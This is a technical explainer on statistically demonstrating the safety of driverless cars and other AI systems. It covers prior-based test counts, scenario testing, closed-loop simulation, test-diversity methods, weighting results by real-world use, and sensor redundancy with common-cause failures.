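n ≈ [ln 19 − ln(b/(1 − b))] / (L − ε)

With b = 0.9, n is (2.944 − 2.197)/0.00009, or about 8,300 tests. With b = 0.5, the second logarithm is zero and n is about 32,700, slightly more than the 29,956 tests of the classical method. The prior belief b reduces the number of tests below the classical figure only if it exceeds about 56%.

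| Belief that θ is at most 1 in 100,000 | Failure-free tests needed | Chance that a system just above the limit passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57,100 | 0.3% |
| 50% | 32,700 | 4% |
| 80% | 17,300 | 18% |
| 90% | 8,300 | 44% |
| 95% | 0 | 100% |

No number of tests can support a claim stricter than ε, because the stated belief allows θ to be exactly ε. Claims close to ε need more tests for a similar reason. If the assessor is 90% sure only that θ is at most 1 in 20,000, the required number of tests rises from 8,300 to about 14,900.

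A strong prior belief does not make the aviation target practical to test either. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program has no dangerous faults, so ε is zero. The formula then gives 0.75/L, a quarter of the classical amount. For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, that is still 750 million hours, or about 85,000 years.

Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for the average failure rate differs from the worst prior for confidence in a limit. An assessor who uses one in place of the other gets an overly optimistic result.

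### Driverless cars

RAND asked how far driverless cars must travel to show that they match the human death rate. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a death. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) found that 69 million would be enough if an assessor is 90% sure, before any road tests, that the cars' death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. If the assessor is only 10% sure, the distance rises to 476 million miles.

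A single death raises the required distance from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles by the formula in the 2020 paper, while the classical figure rises only to 435 million. The assessor has said that the death rate is probably very low, but not how low. After a death, the worst prior therefore puts the favourable 90% on the lowest rate that Zhao and colleagues consider physically possible, 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. Even one death would be extremely unlikely at that rate, so the death counts heavily against the favourable belief.

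Waymo's record covers 271.3 million miles, almost four times the 69 million, but apparently includes two deaths. With two deaths and the same prior, the method requires about 3 billion miles. An assessor would need fewer if they could justify a more detailed belief, for example that the death rate is unlikely to be far below a hundredth of the human rate.

### Building confidence in stages

A company that starts with a few vehicles needs to know whether the next period of operation is likely to be safe, rather than the lifetime failure rate of a fleet of millions. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how far a record without mishaps can support confidence in the safety of the next stage. A mishap here is an accident or other dangerous event that the self-driving functions cause.

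The assessor states only one belief, the probability that the design cannot cause a mishap (θ = 0). The method then finds the worst alternative, a failure rate low enough that the system could plausibly have had no mishaps so far but high enough to pose a serious risk in the next stage. Suppose the belief is 90% and the next stage is five times as long as all past operation. Under the worst alternative, the system had about a 69% chance of operating this long without a mishap and has about a 16% chance of completing the next stage without one. Weighing the two possibilities, given the mishap-free record, gives a 94% chance of no mishap in the next stage.

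This table gives the initial belief needed for three levels of confidence in the next stage:

| Next stage, as a multiple of past operation | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

A moderate initial belief is enough for short stages, and each stage completed safely allows a longer one. For a stage a hundred times as long as past operation, the initial belief must be almost as strong as the final confidence.

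The calculation counts vehicle-months, so a growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. In one example, five vehicles run for two years, or 120 vehicle-months, and the assessor's belief is 92%. With 95% confidence, this supports another 600 vehicle-months. That allowance would last five vehicles ten years, but only about ten months if the maker starts adding ten vehicles a month. Adding three a month for the first year would keep the margin above 15 months. As long as no mishap occurs, the larger fleet then builds up evidence more quickly.

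Bishop and colleagues consider the method suitable for vehicles with simple tasks in closed surroundings, such as heavy trucks in a mine. They do not expect anyone to have a substantial belief that a car for public roads has a θ of exactly zero. For such cars they suggest using a belief that θ is below some very small value, which works as an approximation during early, small-scale operation. The method also assumes that neither the vehicle nor its use changes. After a single mishap, the method gives no confidence because θ can no longer be zero.

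### Whether the prior carries the conclusion

Critics can object, with good reason, that these methods take their conclusion from the assessor's opinion rather than from the tests. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 47% chance of passing the shorter test, which requires 69 million miles without a death, but only a 5% chance of passing under the classical method. The shorter test is convincing only to someone who was already 90% sure that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers.

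An unjustified belief also makes the result unreliable, and the problem can't be detected from the test record. In the example with 8,300 tests, if the evidence justified a belief of only 50% instead of 90%, the same tests would support 68% confidence in the target instead of 95%.

The best defence of using a prior belief is that it is stated openly, so anyone who disagrees with it can repeat the calculation with another. A regulator who uses the classical bound also needs a prior judgement about the car, but can leave it unstated. Stating a belief openly does not make it true, so it still needs evidence, and there are three obvious places to look.

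The first is the development process. Suppose a company's method has produced n earlier products, all of which met the target. Littlewood and Strigini apply a formula that, starting from ignorance, gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next product will meet it too. A 90% probability therefore requires eight successes in a row. Each earlier product must also be known to fail less than once in 100,000 uses, and showing that with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 uses without a failure. Products in wide service might provide such a record, but a company with a new kind of system will not have one.

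The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity for software. In 2011 they still found little hard evidence that recommended practices produce reliable systems. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes an industry document that offers no guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as the rate at which developers find defects, because the available methods did not give trustworthy results.

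Earlier versions of the same system are a closer match, provided the update has not made it worse. Engineers can sometimes show this for a mechanical part by testing the part alone, but a small software repair can introduce a new fault with any failure rate.

Formal methods look most promising for simple parts of a system. Many driverless cars have a safety monitor, a separate subsystem that detects danger and can stop the vehicle. A monitor that brakes when a laser sensor detects a fixed obstacle ahead may be simple enough to verify by conventional methods, even if the main driving software is not. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on how often similar systems, verified in the same way, later turned out to be free of safety faults. But in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini reported that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

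An assessor also cannot verify a monitor once and give it the same credit in every car. The monitor's success depends on the situations the main driving software puts it in, which change when the software changes. In a mine, the monitor can stop the truck whenever something is in the way. In a city, it has to distinguish many more kinds of danger, and a car that stopped at every doubtful object would be of little use to its passengers.

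## Choosing varied and changing scenarios

Most miles of city driving contain none of the dangers a driverless car must handle, so developers construct difficult scenarios and run them in a simulator or on a test track. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) reports that the industry largely resists demonstrating safety by distance driven, because of the cost and danger, and favours constructed scenarios as a complement. Developers still have to decide when to stop testing and work out how much risk remains. It is also unclear whether constructed scenarios make a car safer than the same number of ordinary ones would.

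### From a description to a test case

Zhao and colleagues describe four levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in ordinary language, such as "at night, a pedestrian steps into the road from behind a parked van". An abstract scenario expresses the same situation in a form that a computer can read. A logical scenario adds parameters and gives each one a range, and a concrete scenario picks a single value for every parameter. Only a concrete scenario can be run as a test. In an invented example, the last two levels might look like this:

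| Parameter | Range in the logical scenario | Value in one concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car | 15 to 35 miles per hour | 30 miles per hour |
| Distance at which the pedestrian appears | 30 to 130 feet | 70 feet |
| Speed of the pedestrian | 2 to 6 miles per hour | 3 miles per hour |
| Clothing | pale or dark | dark |
| Road surface | dry or wet | dry |

The values a tester chooses can decide whether the system passes. Suppose the system takes half a second to react and the car then slows by 22 feet per second every second. At 30 miles per hour, the car travels 22 feet before braking and 44 feet while braking, so it needs 66 feet to stop. It would pass a test that gives it 70 feet but fail one that gives it 60. A tester who runs only the 70-foot case has covered the logical scenario without finding the failure.

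Nobody can run every concrete scenario, because speed and distance vary continuously. Dividing each of the three numerical ranges into ten steps would give 4,000 concrete scenarios from this one description. The step size is arbitrary, which Zhao and colleagues consider a weakness of coverage figures.

### When the surroundings react

The concrete values determine how the scenario starts. The rest depends partly on the car, because the pedestrian may stop when they see it approach. A recording of a real drive can't include that reaction.

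In an open-loop test, the system receives recorded sensor data and plans a path, but the plan has no effect on the next frame. In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out the plan and generates what the sensors would detect as a result. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, write the closed loop as two equations:

u_t = π(z_t)

z_{t+1} = Φ(z_t, u_t)

Here z_t is the system's input at time t, including its own motion and recent history. The planner π turns this input into a requested movement u_t, and the simulator Φ carries out the request and produces the next input. An open-loop test uses only the first equation and takes every z_t from the recording.

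Small errors can accumulate in a closed loop. Suppose a planner steers four inches too far to the right every second. In an open-loop test, each new frame puts the car back on the recorded path, so the error never exceeds four inches. In a closed loop, the car is more than three feet off course after ten seconds. Its cameras then show the road from a position that may have been rare in training, which can make the next error larger.

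Replayed traffic can produce false alarms as well as missed failures. If the system brakes earlier than the human driver did, a replayed car behind may run into it, although a real driver would have slowed down. If another driver made room for the human driver, the replayed car will make room at the same moment, even if the system merges dangerously. Recorded conversations cause the same problem in tests of language models, because the user wrote the next message in reply to an answer that the new model may not give.

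In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for systems that researchers had tested both open-loop and closed-loop. Among seven systems, closeness to the recorded human path did not predict the closed-loop driving score. UniAD stayed closest to the path but had the second-lowest driving score. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between path error and driving score, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always went with a better score. Recalculating from their table gives −0.14. With only seven systems, neither figure is clearly different from zero.

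A newer open-loop score, from the NAVSIM benchmark, checks each planned path for collisions, leaving the road and progress, among other things. Its ranking of eight systems correlated much better with the closed-loop ranking, at 0.90. Some systems still ranked differently. SafeDrive, for example, had the best collision score of the eight and came third overall on NAVSIM, but fifth in the closed loop, where driving too slowly is penalized.

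Neither score is a failure rate. The closed-loop score multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for infractions, so a car that gets further but commits more infractions can score the same as a more cautious one. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, tested two planners whose driving scores were within 0.02 of each other, but one got further by driving more aggressively and the other committed proportionally fewer infractions. Replay could not have revealed this difference, because the recording determines how far the car gets.

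An overall score can also omit a failure. Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of similar paths in which one path ran against traffic for an average of 8.8 metres. The original NAVSIM score gives no weight to driving direction, and the mean difference between the paths' scores was 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1. An assessor who wants to estimate θ therefore has to record failures directly.

Closed-loop results also depend on the simulator. Zhu and colleagues found that an improvement from further training could reverse when the simulated car tracked its plans with a controller instead of following them exactly. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) also lists controller details and simulator dynamics among the reasons the two kinds of test disagree. It recommends using at least one test based on real recordings and one with reactive traffic.

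Some researchers keep the other road users on their recorded paths even when the car under test moves freely. *DriveE2E* (2025) does this to make its tests realistic and repeatable, and acknowledges that the other road users then do not respond to the car. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses reactive traffic for training but not for testing, because the model steering the traffic could otherwise cause a poor result. This is a good reason when comparing two planners, but a weaker one when estimating θ, because other people's reactions are part of the operational profile. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces traffic that follows simple rules with traffic controlled by a learned model, and reports more realistic and varied behaviour.

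### Ways to obtain variety

The most direct method is to divide the operational design domain into classes, such as logical scenarios, and test each class at least once. As Zhao and colleagues explain, this saves tests if failures cluster in certain classes and the tester can guess which. It works best when the system behaves similarly throughout a class, which it does not in the pedestrian scenario above, where the result changes between 60 and 70 feet.

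The number of possible test scenarios grows quickly as conditions are added. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) considers test prompts with eight features, such as topic, tone and rate of misspelling, each with five possible values. That gives 5⁸, or 390,625, combinations. Testing them all at five seconds each would take more than 20 days.

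Combinatorial testing reduces the number by covering every pair of values, or every triple, instead of every full combination. Take three conditions with two values each: day or night, pale or dark clothing, and a pedestrian who is in open view or steps out from behind a van. There are eight full combinations, but four tests cover all 12 pairs:

| Test | Time | Clothing | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
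| 1 | Day | Pale | In open view |
| 2 | Day | Dark | Behind a van |
| 3 | Night | Pale | Behind a van |
| 4 | Night | Dark | In open view |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of values. The reduction in tests grows with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with two values each have 1,024 possible combinations, but six well-chosen tests can cover every pair of values for any two conditions.

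These four tests would find any fault that appears whenever two particular conditions are both present, such as night and a van. They would miss the fault in the earlier invented example, where the system failed only when a pedestrian in dark clothing stepped out from behind a van at night. The other four combinations also cover every pair and include this case, so whether a pairwise test set finds the fault depends on chance. Covering every triple would guarantee that the case is tested, but with only three conditions that means running all eight combinations.

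Adaptive random testing spaces tests apart without a list of classes. The tester draws several random candidates, measures how far each is from its nearest neighbour among the tests already run, and runs the candidate with the largest distance. The idea is that inputs on which a system fails tend to lie close together. If a test passes, its neighbours will probably pass too, so the next test should be far from it.

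Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025) adapted this method to prompts in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*. One of their distance measures treats two texts as close if compressing them together produces a file only slightly larger than compressing one of them alone. They also tried measuring distance only from prompts that the model had answered correctly. The search could then return to prompts near a failure, which is useful because several similar failures may help a developer see what is wrong with a prompt.

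Another option is to reward a test generator for producing tests that differ from earlier ones. Sorokin and colleagues start with random combinations of features and have a language model turn each combination into a prompt. A second model grades the tested system's answers, and an evolutionary algorithm then mixes and alters the combinations that led to the worst answers. The researchers keep an archive of failures and also reward each new prompt for its distance from the nearest one in the archive, so that the search doesn't converge on a few similar failures. They regularly replace some of the least successful prompts with new ones, and one version of the method chooses the replacements furthest from the archive.

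### Whether variety predicts the faults found

Testing prompts that differ from one another often finds failures sooner, but not always. Yoon and colleagues tested 46 prompt templates on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. They scored each order of testing from 0 to 100, with higher scores for finding failures earlier. A random order scores about 50. Ordering the prompts by compression distance raised the score by about 7 points on average. On a navigation task the score rose from 48.3 to 82.6, but on one logical-deduction task it fell from 49.9 to 35.6. Testers can't tell in advance whether the method will help on their task, but the average gain suggests it is worth trying when each test is expensive.

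Sorokin and colleagues ran more than a million tests on chatbots and in-car assistants. They clustered all the failures by similarity and treated each cluster as one kind of failure. The table gives averages calculated from their results for two of the five systems after two hours of testing. In one set of tests, they tried to provoke harmful answers from six language models. In the other, they gave commands to an open-source car-control assistant running on three different models.

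| Method | Failures, harmful answers | Kinds reached | Failures, car control | Kinds reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for failures only | 207 | 50% | 90 | 47% |
| Search also rewarded for difference, with distant replacements | 120 | 58% | 50 | 50% |
| Combinations of four features | 83 | 61% | 57 | 28% |
| Random combinations | 77 | 65% | 25 | 54% |

Searching only for failures found the most failures, but they were more alike. Rewarding the search for difference as well produced fewer but more varied failures. Across all five systems, the search that rewarded difference found 78% of the kinds of failure, the same as random combinations, while the failure-only search found 72%. Combinatorial testing had mixed results. On the car-control assistant, it found more than twice as many failures as random combinations, but they fell into about half as many kinds.

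The percentages compare equal-sized samples of failures from each method. They measure how varied the failures are, not how many kinds each method found in two hours. The plain search found 2.7 times as many harmful answers as random combinations did, so it may have found more kinds of failure in total.

The grading is also uncertain. Sorokin and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the judge, and its accuracy was 0.79 out of 1 on labelled examples of harmful and harmless answers. A search for answers that the judge scores poorly may also collect answers that it has misgraded.

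Researchers have also tried to measure variety inside neural networks, such as those used for image recognition. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test. Testers of ordinary software count the lines of code that their tests run, but almost any input to a neural network runs the same lines, while the neurons it activates vary. The 10,000 images in a standard test set of handwritten digits activated between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. *DeepXplore* presented neuron coverage as a good indicator of how thorough a test set is.

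Later studies gave reasons to doubt the value of neuron coverage. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the finding stated in its title. Harel and colleagues found that raising neuron coverage can produce less natural inputs and can even coincide with finding fewer faults. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that at least one refined version of the measure rises as a test set includes more classes of image, mainly when there are few classes to begin with. Two other versions hardly correlate with the number of classes.

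*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent criticism. It examines a measure from 2023 that adds up how strongly the outputs of neurons vary, alone and together. Adding tests can lower this measure. For example, if two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100, but two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5. The measure's designers dealt with this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same images changed it by up to 10.4%.

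Kim and colleagues also dispute the assumption that a test set with more coverage should reveal more faults. They created 101 deliberately damaged versions of an image classifier. The ordinary test images exposed 44 of them, and a set of slightly altered images, which the 2023 study had assumed to be weaker, exposed 46. This contradicts the assumed order, although a difference of two does not show that the altered images are better.

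The evidence is more favourable for some measures based on the inputs themselves. Kim and colleagues cite a 2023 method that learns the main features of the images and counts which combinations of them the tests include, and they describe its correlation with fault detection as strong. But even a good measure of variety can reach 100% with few tests. When Kim and colleagues grouped the 10,000 test images of a standard photograph collection into 40 clusters, one image from each was enough to cover them all. Even if those 40 images had been a random sample from real use, classifying all of them correctly would only have supported an upper limit of about 7% on the failure rate.

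### Turning varied tests into a risk figure

To get from a set of classes to a failure probability, the assessor needs to know how often each class occurs. Zhao and colleagues give the formula:

θ = Σ θ_i · Op_i

θ_i is the failure probability within class i, and Op_i is the share of real use that falls into that class. Suppose a developer tests a pedestrian-braking system 10,000 times in each of three classes:

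| Class | Share of use, Op_i | Failures in 10,000 tests | θ_i | Contribution to θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 89% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Night, pedestrian in open view | 10% | 2 | 0.0002 | 0.00002 |
| Night, pedestrian behind an obstacle | 1% | 50 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |

The estimate of θ is 0.00007, or about 1 in 14,000. Dividing all 52 failures by all 30,000 tests would give 1 in 577, about 25 times too high, because a third of the tests come from a class that makes up only 1% of real use.

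In another city with more traffic at night, the shares might be 60%, 30% and 10%. The same test results would give a θ of 0.00056, eight times higher. Coverage is 100% in both cities because the developer has tested all three classes, so full coverage doesn't show how large the risk is without the shares.

The shares are often uncertain and can change over time. The National Academies propose public data sets that divide a task into scenarios and list how severe the harm could be in each. Developers would then have to keep the risk acceptable across a range of possible shares. In the example, an assessor who expects the system to be used in both cities would report the higher figure, 0.00056.

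Calculating an upper limit on θ requires an upper limit for each class. One simple and cautious method is to allow each of the three limits a 1.67% chance of being too low, so that together they hold with at least 95% confidence. In the first city, the limits are 4.1, 7.8 and 67 failures per 10,000 scenarios. Weighting them by the shares gives an upper limit on θ of about 1 in 2,000, and more than 70% of it comes from daylight, where no test failed. Ten times as many daylight tests, still without a failure, would lower the limit to about 1 in 5,500. Uneventful tests, which directed testing is designed to avoid, can therefore reduce uncertainty the most.

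The formula also requires the tests within each class to reflect how often each scenario occurs there. Developers often use an algorithm to search each class for its hardest cases. This makes θ_i too high unless they correct for the search with importance sampling, which reweights the results to match each case's real frequency. The sum leaves out any kind of scenario missing from the list.

### Comparing random and directed testing

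Directed testing can make a system safer even when it does not measure the risk. Zhao and colleagues compare it with random testing by adapting a model that Frankl, Hamlet, Littlewood and Strigini published in 1998. The simplest version assumes that the system has a single fault, which causes a failure with probability q in a random scenario. It also assumes that if a test exposes the fault, the developer repairs it completely without introducing another.

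After t random tests, the chance that the fault has escaped detection is (1 − q)ᵗ. The failure probability is then still q, and otherwise it is zero. The expected risk after testing is therefore

q(1 − q)ᵗ

If each directed test has a probability d of exposing the fault, the expected risk after t directed tests is

q(1 − d)ᵗ

Directed testing is better exactly when d is greater than q. Take a fault with q = 1 in 10,000 and a budget of 10,000 tests:

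| Method | Chance that the fault escapes | Expected risk after testing |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37% | 1 in 27,000 |
| Directed, d = 0.001 | 0.005% | 1 in 220 million |
| Directed, d = 0.00001 | 90% | 1 in 11,000 |

Directed testing almost certainly finds the fault when d = 0.001. When d = 0.00001, it barely lowers the risk from the original 1 in 10,000, and random testing does much better.

The same test plan could produce either value of d. Suppose the developer divides the domain into 100 classes and runs 100 tests in each, choosing scenarios within a class in proportion to how often they occur in real use. If the fault lies entirely in a class that makes up 0.1% of use, it affects a tenth of the scenarios there, and 100 tests are almost certain to expose it. If the developer ran 10,000 random tests instead, only about ten would fall in that class. If the fault lies entirely in a class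 that makes up 10% of use, it affects only one scenario in 1,000 there. The 100 directed tests then have about a 10% chance of exposing it, while about 1,000 of the random tests would fall in that class. Averaged over all 10,000 directed tests, d is 0.001 in the first case and 0.00001 in the second.

Testing n classes equally is therefore better at finding faults in classes that make up less than 1/n of real use, and worse at finding faults in more common classes. Because developers choose scenarios that they consider dangerous, they can reasonably expect d to be greater than q for the kinds of fault they have in mind. But d could be far below q for a fault that nobody has imagined, such as a misread road marking in ordinary daylight.

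Real systems have many faults, and some matter far more than others. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by Adams of large IBM systems, in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing a thousand such faults reduces the failure rate by as much as removing one that causes a failure every five years. A search that finds hundreds of failures may therefore reduce the risk less than a random test that finds one. But random testing can take a very long time to find a rare fault with severe consequences.

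A developer can use both methods, starting with directed tests, which are most useful while there are still faults to find and repair. To bound the failure rate of the finished system, the developer then needs a new set of random tests, run after the last repair. The developer cannot simply add passed directed tests to that count, because their weight depends on d, which is unknown for faults that nobody has found yet. If each directed test were known to be ten times as likely as a random one to expose any remaining fault, 10,000 passes would count as 100,000 random ones.

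## Testing several sensors together

A driverless car can react to a pedestrian in fog only if its sensors detect the person, and fog affects each kind of sensor differently. Developers commonly fit cameras, lidar and radar to the same car so that one sensor can detect what another misses. A test scenario for such a car has to produce the right data in all the sensors at once. The assessor also has to work out how far the extra sensors reduce the failure probability. The reduction is often much smaller than multiplying the sensors' separate miss rates would suggest.

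### What each sensor measures

A camera records colour and brightness in fine detail, but software has to calculate distances from the image. Lidar sends out laser light and usually times the reflections, which gives a cloud of points at known distances. Radar uses radio waves and also measures speed. It measures direction about ten times less accurately than cameras and lidar, according to *Roadmap on Signal Processing for Next Generation Measurement Systems* (2021).

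Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed what goes wrong with each sensor. The table gives some of their examples:

| Sensor | Surroundings that degrade it | Faults inside the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Darkness, glare, fog, raindrops on the lens | Cracked lens, dead pixels |
| Lidar | Fog, rain, snow, dirt on the window, surfaces that absorb light, other lidars | Weakening laser, worn scanning parts |
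| Radar | Water or dirt on the cover, reflections that create "ghost" objects | Failing amplifier or antenna elements |

Bad calibration and software errors can affect all three, and several faults can occur together.

Radar is the sensor least affected by bad weather, but it can miss many objects in any weather. *TransCAR* (2023) found that the radar in nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, missed 36% of cars and 78% of pedestrians. The radar had a narrow vertical field of view, and its wide beams made small objects hard to detect. Newer "4D" radars also measure height.

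### Early and late fusion

A fusion system combines data from several sensors. In early fusion, a single neural network takes in all the data and produces one list of objects. Many such networks first convert camera and lidar data into a shared map of the surroundings from above. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the system merges their results.

Early fusion can use evidence that would be too weak in any one sensor, such as a dim outline in the image and a few lidar points in the same place. However, the network may need all of its inputs. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the example of mud on the front camera. A system designed around all three sensors would probably not work, while one with a separate radar and lidar channel might keep driving safely.

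The choice also affects how an assessor can test the system. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) point out that an early-fusion network can only be tested as a whole. It has no separate detectors whose miss rates the assessor could measure and combine.

A second sensor does not guarantee a working backup. When *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) removed all the lidar points from the input of several fusion systems, the systems detected nothing, even though their cameras still worked. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) still found that lidar faults harmed detection more than camera faults did, because fusion methods rely mainly on lidar.

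### Making one cause affect every sensor

Suppose a tester wants to add fog to a recorded drive. In the camera image, distant objects should lose contrast. The lidar should lose range and return fewer points, while the radar data should hardly change. All these changes have to match the same fog density from one frame to the next.

*MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) simulated matching fog and snow in camera and lidar data. For fog, it simulated the effect on the lidar data, then used matching settings to add fog to the images, with visibility of 300, 150 or 50 metres. For snow, it used a simulator that treats flakes as opaque spheres, calculates reflections from wet surfaces, and alters both kinds of data to match a given rate of snowfall. Radar is harder to include. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) reports that no public benchmark for cars that share sensor data had combined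 4D radar, an all-round view and physics-based weather simulation, and it released two data sets to help fill this gap.

An inserted object must also appear consistently in every sensor's data. If a tester adds a walking pedestrian to the camera image, they must also add lidar points on the pedestrian's body, remove the lidar points on the wall that the body would hide, and add a radar reflection that moves at walking speed. If the tester changes only the image, the lidar data will still show the wall where the pedestrian should be. A fusion system that ignores this pedestrian may be responding sensibly to contradictory data, so the miss reveals little about how it would respond to a real person.

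Adding noise to each sensor separately can make a system look far safer than it is. Suppose fog occurs in 1% of scenarios, and that in fog the camera and the lidar each miss 10% of pedestrians, independently of each other. In clear weather they miss none. If a tester added fog to the camera data in a random 1% of scenarios and to the lidar data in a separately chosen random 1%, both sensors would be in fog in only 1 in 10,000 scenarios, and both would miss the pedestrian in 1 in a million scenarios. Real fog affects both sensors at once, so the true joint miss rate is 1% × 10% × 10%, or 1 in 10,000. The test understates it by a factor of 100.

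Fusion also requires the sensors to be synchronized and aligned. At 30 miles per hour a car travels 44 feet per second, so if a camera frame is a tenth of a second older than the lidar scan, their positions for a parked van will differ by 4.4 feet. If vibration or heat turns a camera by one degree, a pedestrian 100 feet away appears to shift sideways by 1.7 feet. With three degrees, the shift would be more than 5 feet, which could make the pedestrian appear to be on the pavement instead of the road. Tests of a single sensor can miss these faults because each sensor's data may look normal. Liu and colleagues therefore included misalignments of one to three degrees and simulated timing errors by repeating old frames.

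Researchers have tested the loss of a sensor by removing two, four or five of a car's six cameras, or some of the lidar's beams. How long a fault lasts also matters. A camera that freezes for one frame may do no harm, but if it freezes for two seconds, a car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers 88 feet without a new image from it. Possenti and colleagues provide 94 software routines that imitate faults in cameras (41), lidar (27) and radar (26). The tester can make a fault last for several consecutive frames, and the software labels each frame with the fault and its severity.

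### What the benchmarks found

Liu and colleagues ran six camera-lidar detectors on nuScenes recordings with 16 kinds of corruption, each at three levels of severity. The score, out of 100, combines how many objects a detector finds with how accurately it places and describes them. The last column follows from the other two:

| Detector | Score on clean data | Share kept under corruption | Average score under corruption |
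|---|---|---|---|
| IS-Fusion | 74.0 | 62% | 46 |
| SparseFusion | 73.2 | 60% | 44 |
| CMT | 72.9 | 67% | 49 |
| BEVFusion | 71.4 | 55% | 39 |
| TransFusion | 70.8 | 60% | 43 |
| DeepInteraction | 69.1 | 59% | 41 |

IS-Fusion scored highest on clean data, but CMT did best under corruption, so a developer who chose a detector by its clean score would not have picked the best one for bad conditions.

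The detectors' scores fell only slightly when some camera images were missing or when the lidar lost part of its echoes, but they fell substantially when both happened together. Tests that disable one sensor at a time would not have revealed this. The scores held up in fog with 300 or 150 metres of visibility but dropped sharply at 50 metres, so a test in moderate fog would have given false reassurance.

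Detectors lost less on another benchmark, nuScenes-C. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports that its detector's score fell from 74.9 to 68.5 on average over 20 corruptions, a loss of 9%. For *DepthFusion* (2025), the score fell from about 69.8 to 63.1, or 10%. The detectors in the table lost between 33% and 45%. Better designs may explain part of the difference, but the scoring and the corruptions also differ, and six of the 16 corruptions in MSC-Bench disable part of the camera and lidar data at the same time. MambaFusion beat an earlier system, RoboFusion, by 1.7 points in rain but scored 1.9 points lower in snow, which its developers attribute to snow degrading both camera and lidar data.

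An extra sensor can also make detection worse. *RAF* (2026) studied combinations of camera, lidar and 4D radar in bad weather. Adding lidar to one camera-radar detector raised its score from 41.5 to 66.4, but adding a camera to a lidar-radar detector had mixed results. Its score for locating objects on a map fell in two of seven weather conditions, and its score for locating them in three dimensions fell in five. These drops probably occurred because the network treated rain or snow on the lens as information about the road.

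A system's good scores in bad weather may not carry over to types of weather missing from its training data. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) notes that many evaluations use the same types of weather for training and testing. A detector trained on snow may do well in a snow test and still fail in a sandstorm.

None of these scores estimates θ. They count objects found in individual frames, including objects that pose no danger, and the MSC-Bench average gives 50-metre fog the same weight as 300-metre fog, however often each occurs.

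### Whether redundancy multiplies safety

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and the car brakes if either detects someone. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian only once in a million. Now suppose that a share β of each sensor's misses comes from common-cause failures, in which one condition makes both sensors miss. With p for the miss rate of each sensor, the joint miss rate is

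βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is the shared misses, and the second is the chance that two unrelated misses coincide.

| Share of misses with a common cause, β | Joint miss rate | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 | |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 11 times higher |
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 | 51 times higher |
| 25% | 1 in 4,000 | 251 times higher |

Even when only 1% of misses have a common cause, those misses account for about nine-tenths of the joint rate. Improving the sensors also lowers the joint rate less than it would if they missed independently. If both became ten times better and β stayed at 5%, the joint rate would fall tenfold, to 1 in 200,000, rather than a hundredfold.

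A car that brakes when either of two sensors reports a pedestrian also brakes for either sensor's false alarms, so it has roughly twice as many as with one sensor. A car with three sensors could brake only when at least two report a pedestrian. If the misses were independent, this system would miss about 3p² of pedestrians, or 3 in a million, and it would ignore most false alarms. Gottschalk and colleagues describe the same trade-off for groups of neural networks.

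Independence would also greatly reduce the number of tests needed. By the zero-failure bound, showing that the joint miss rate is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million tests. Showing that one sensor's miss rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes only about 3,000, or about 3,700 if the limits for both sensors must hold together with 95% confidence. Developers may understandably want to run the shorter tests and multiply the results.

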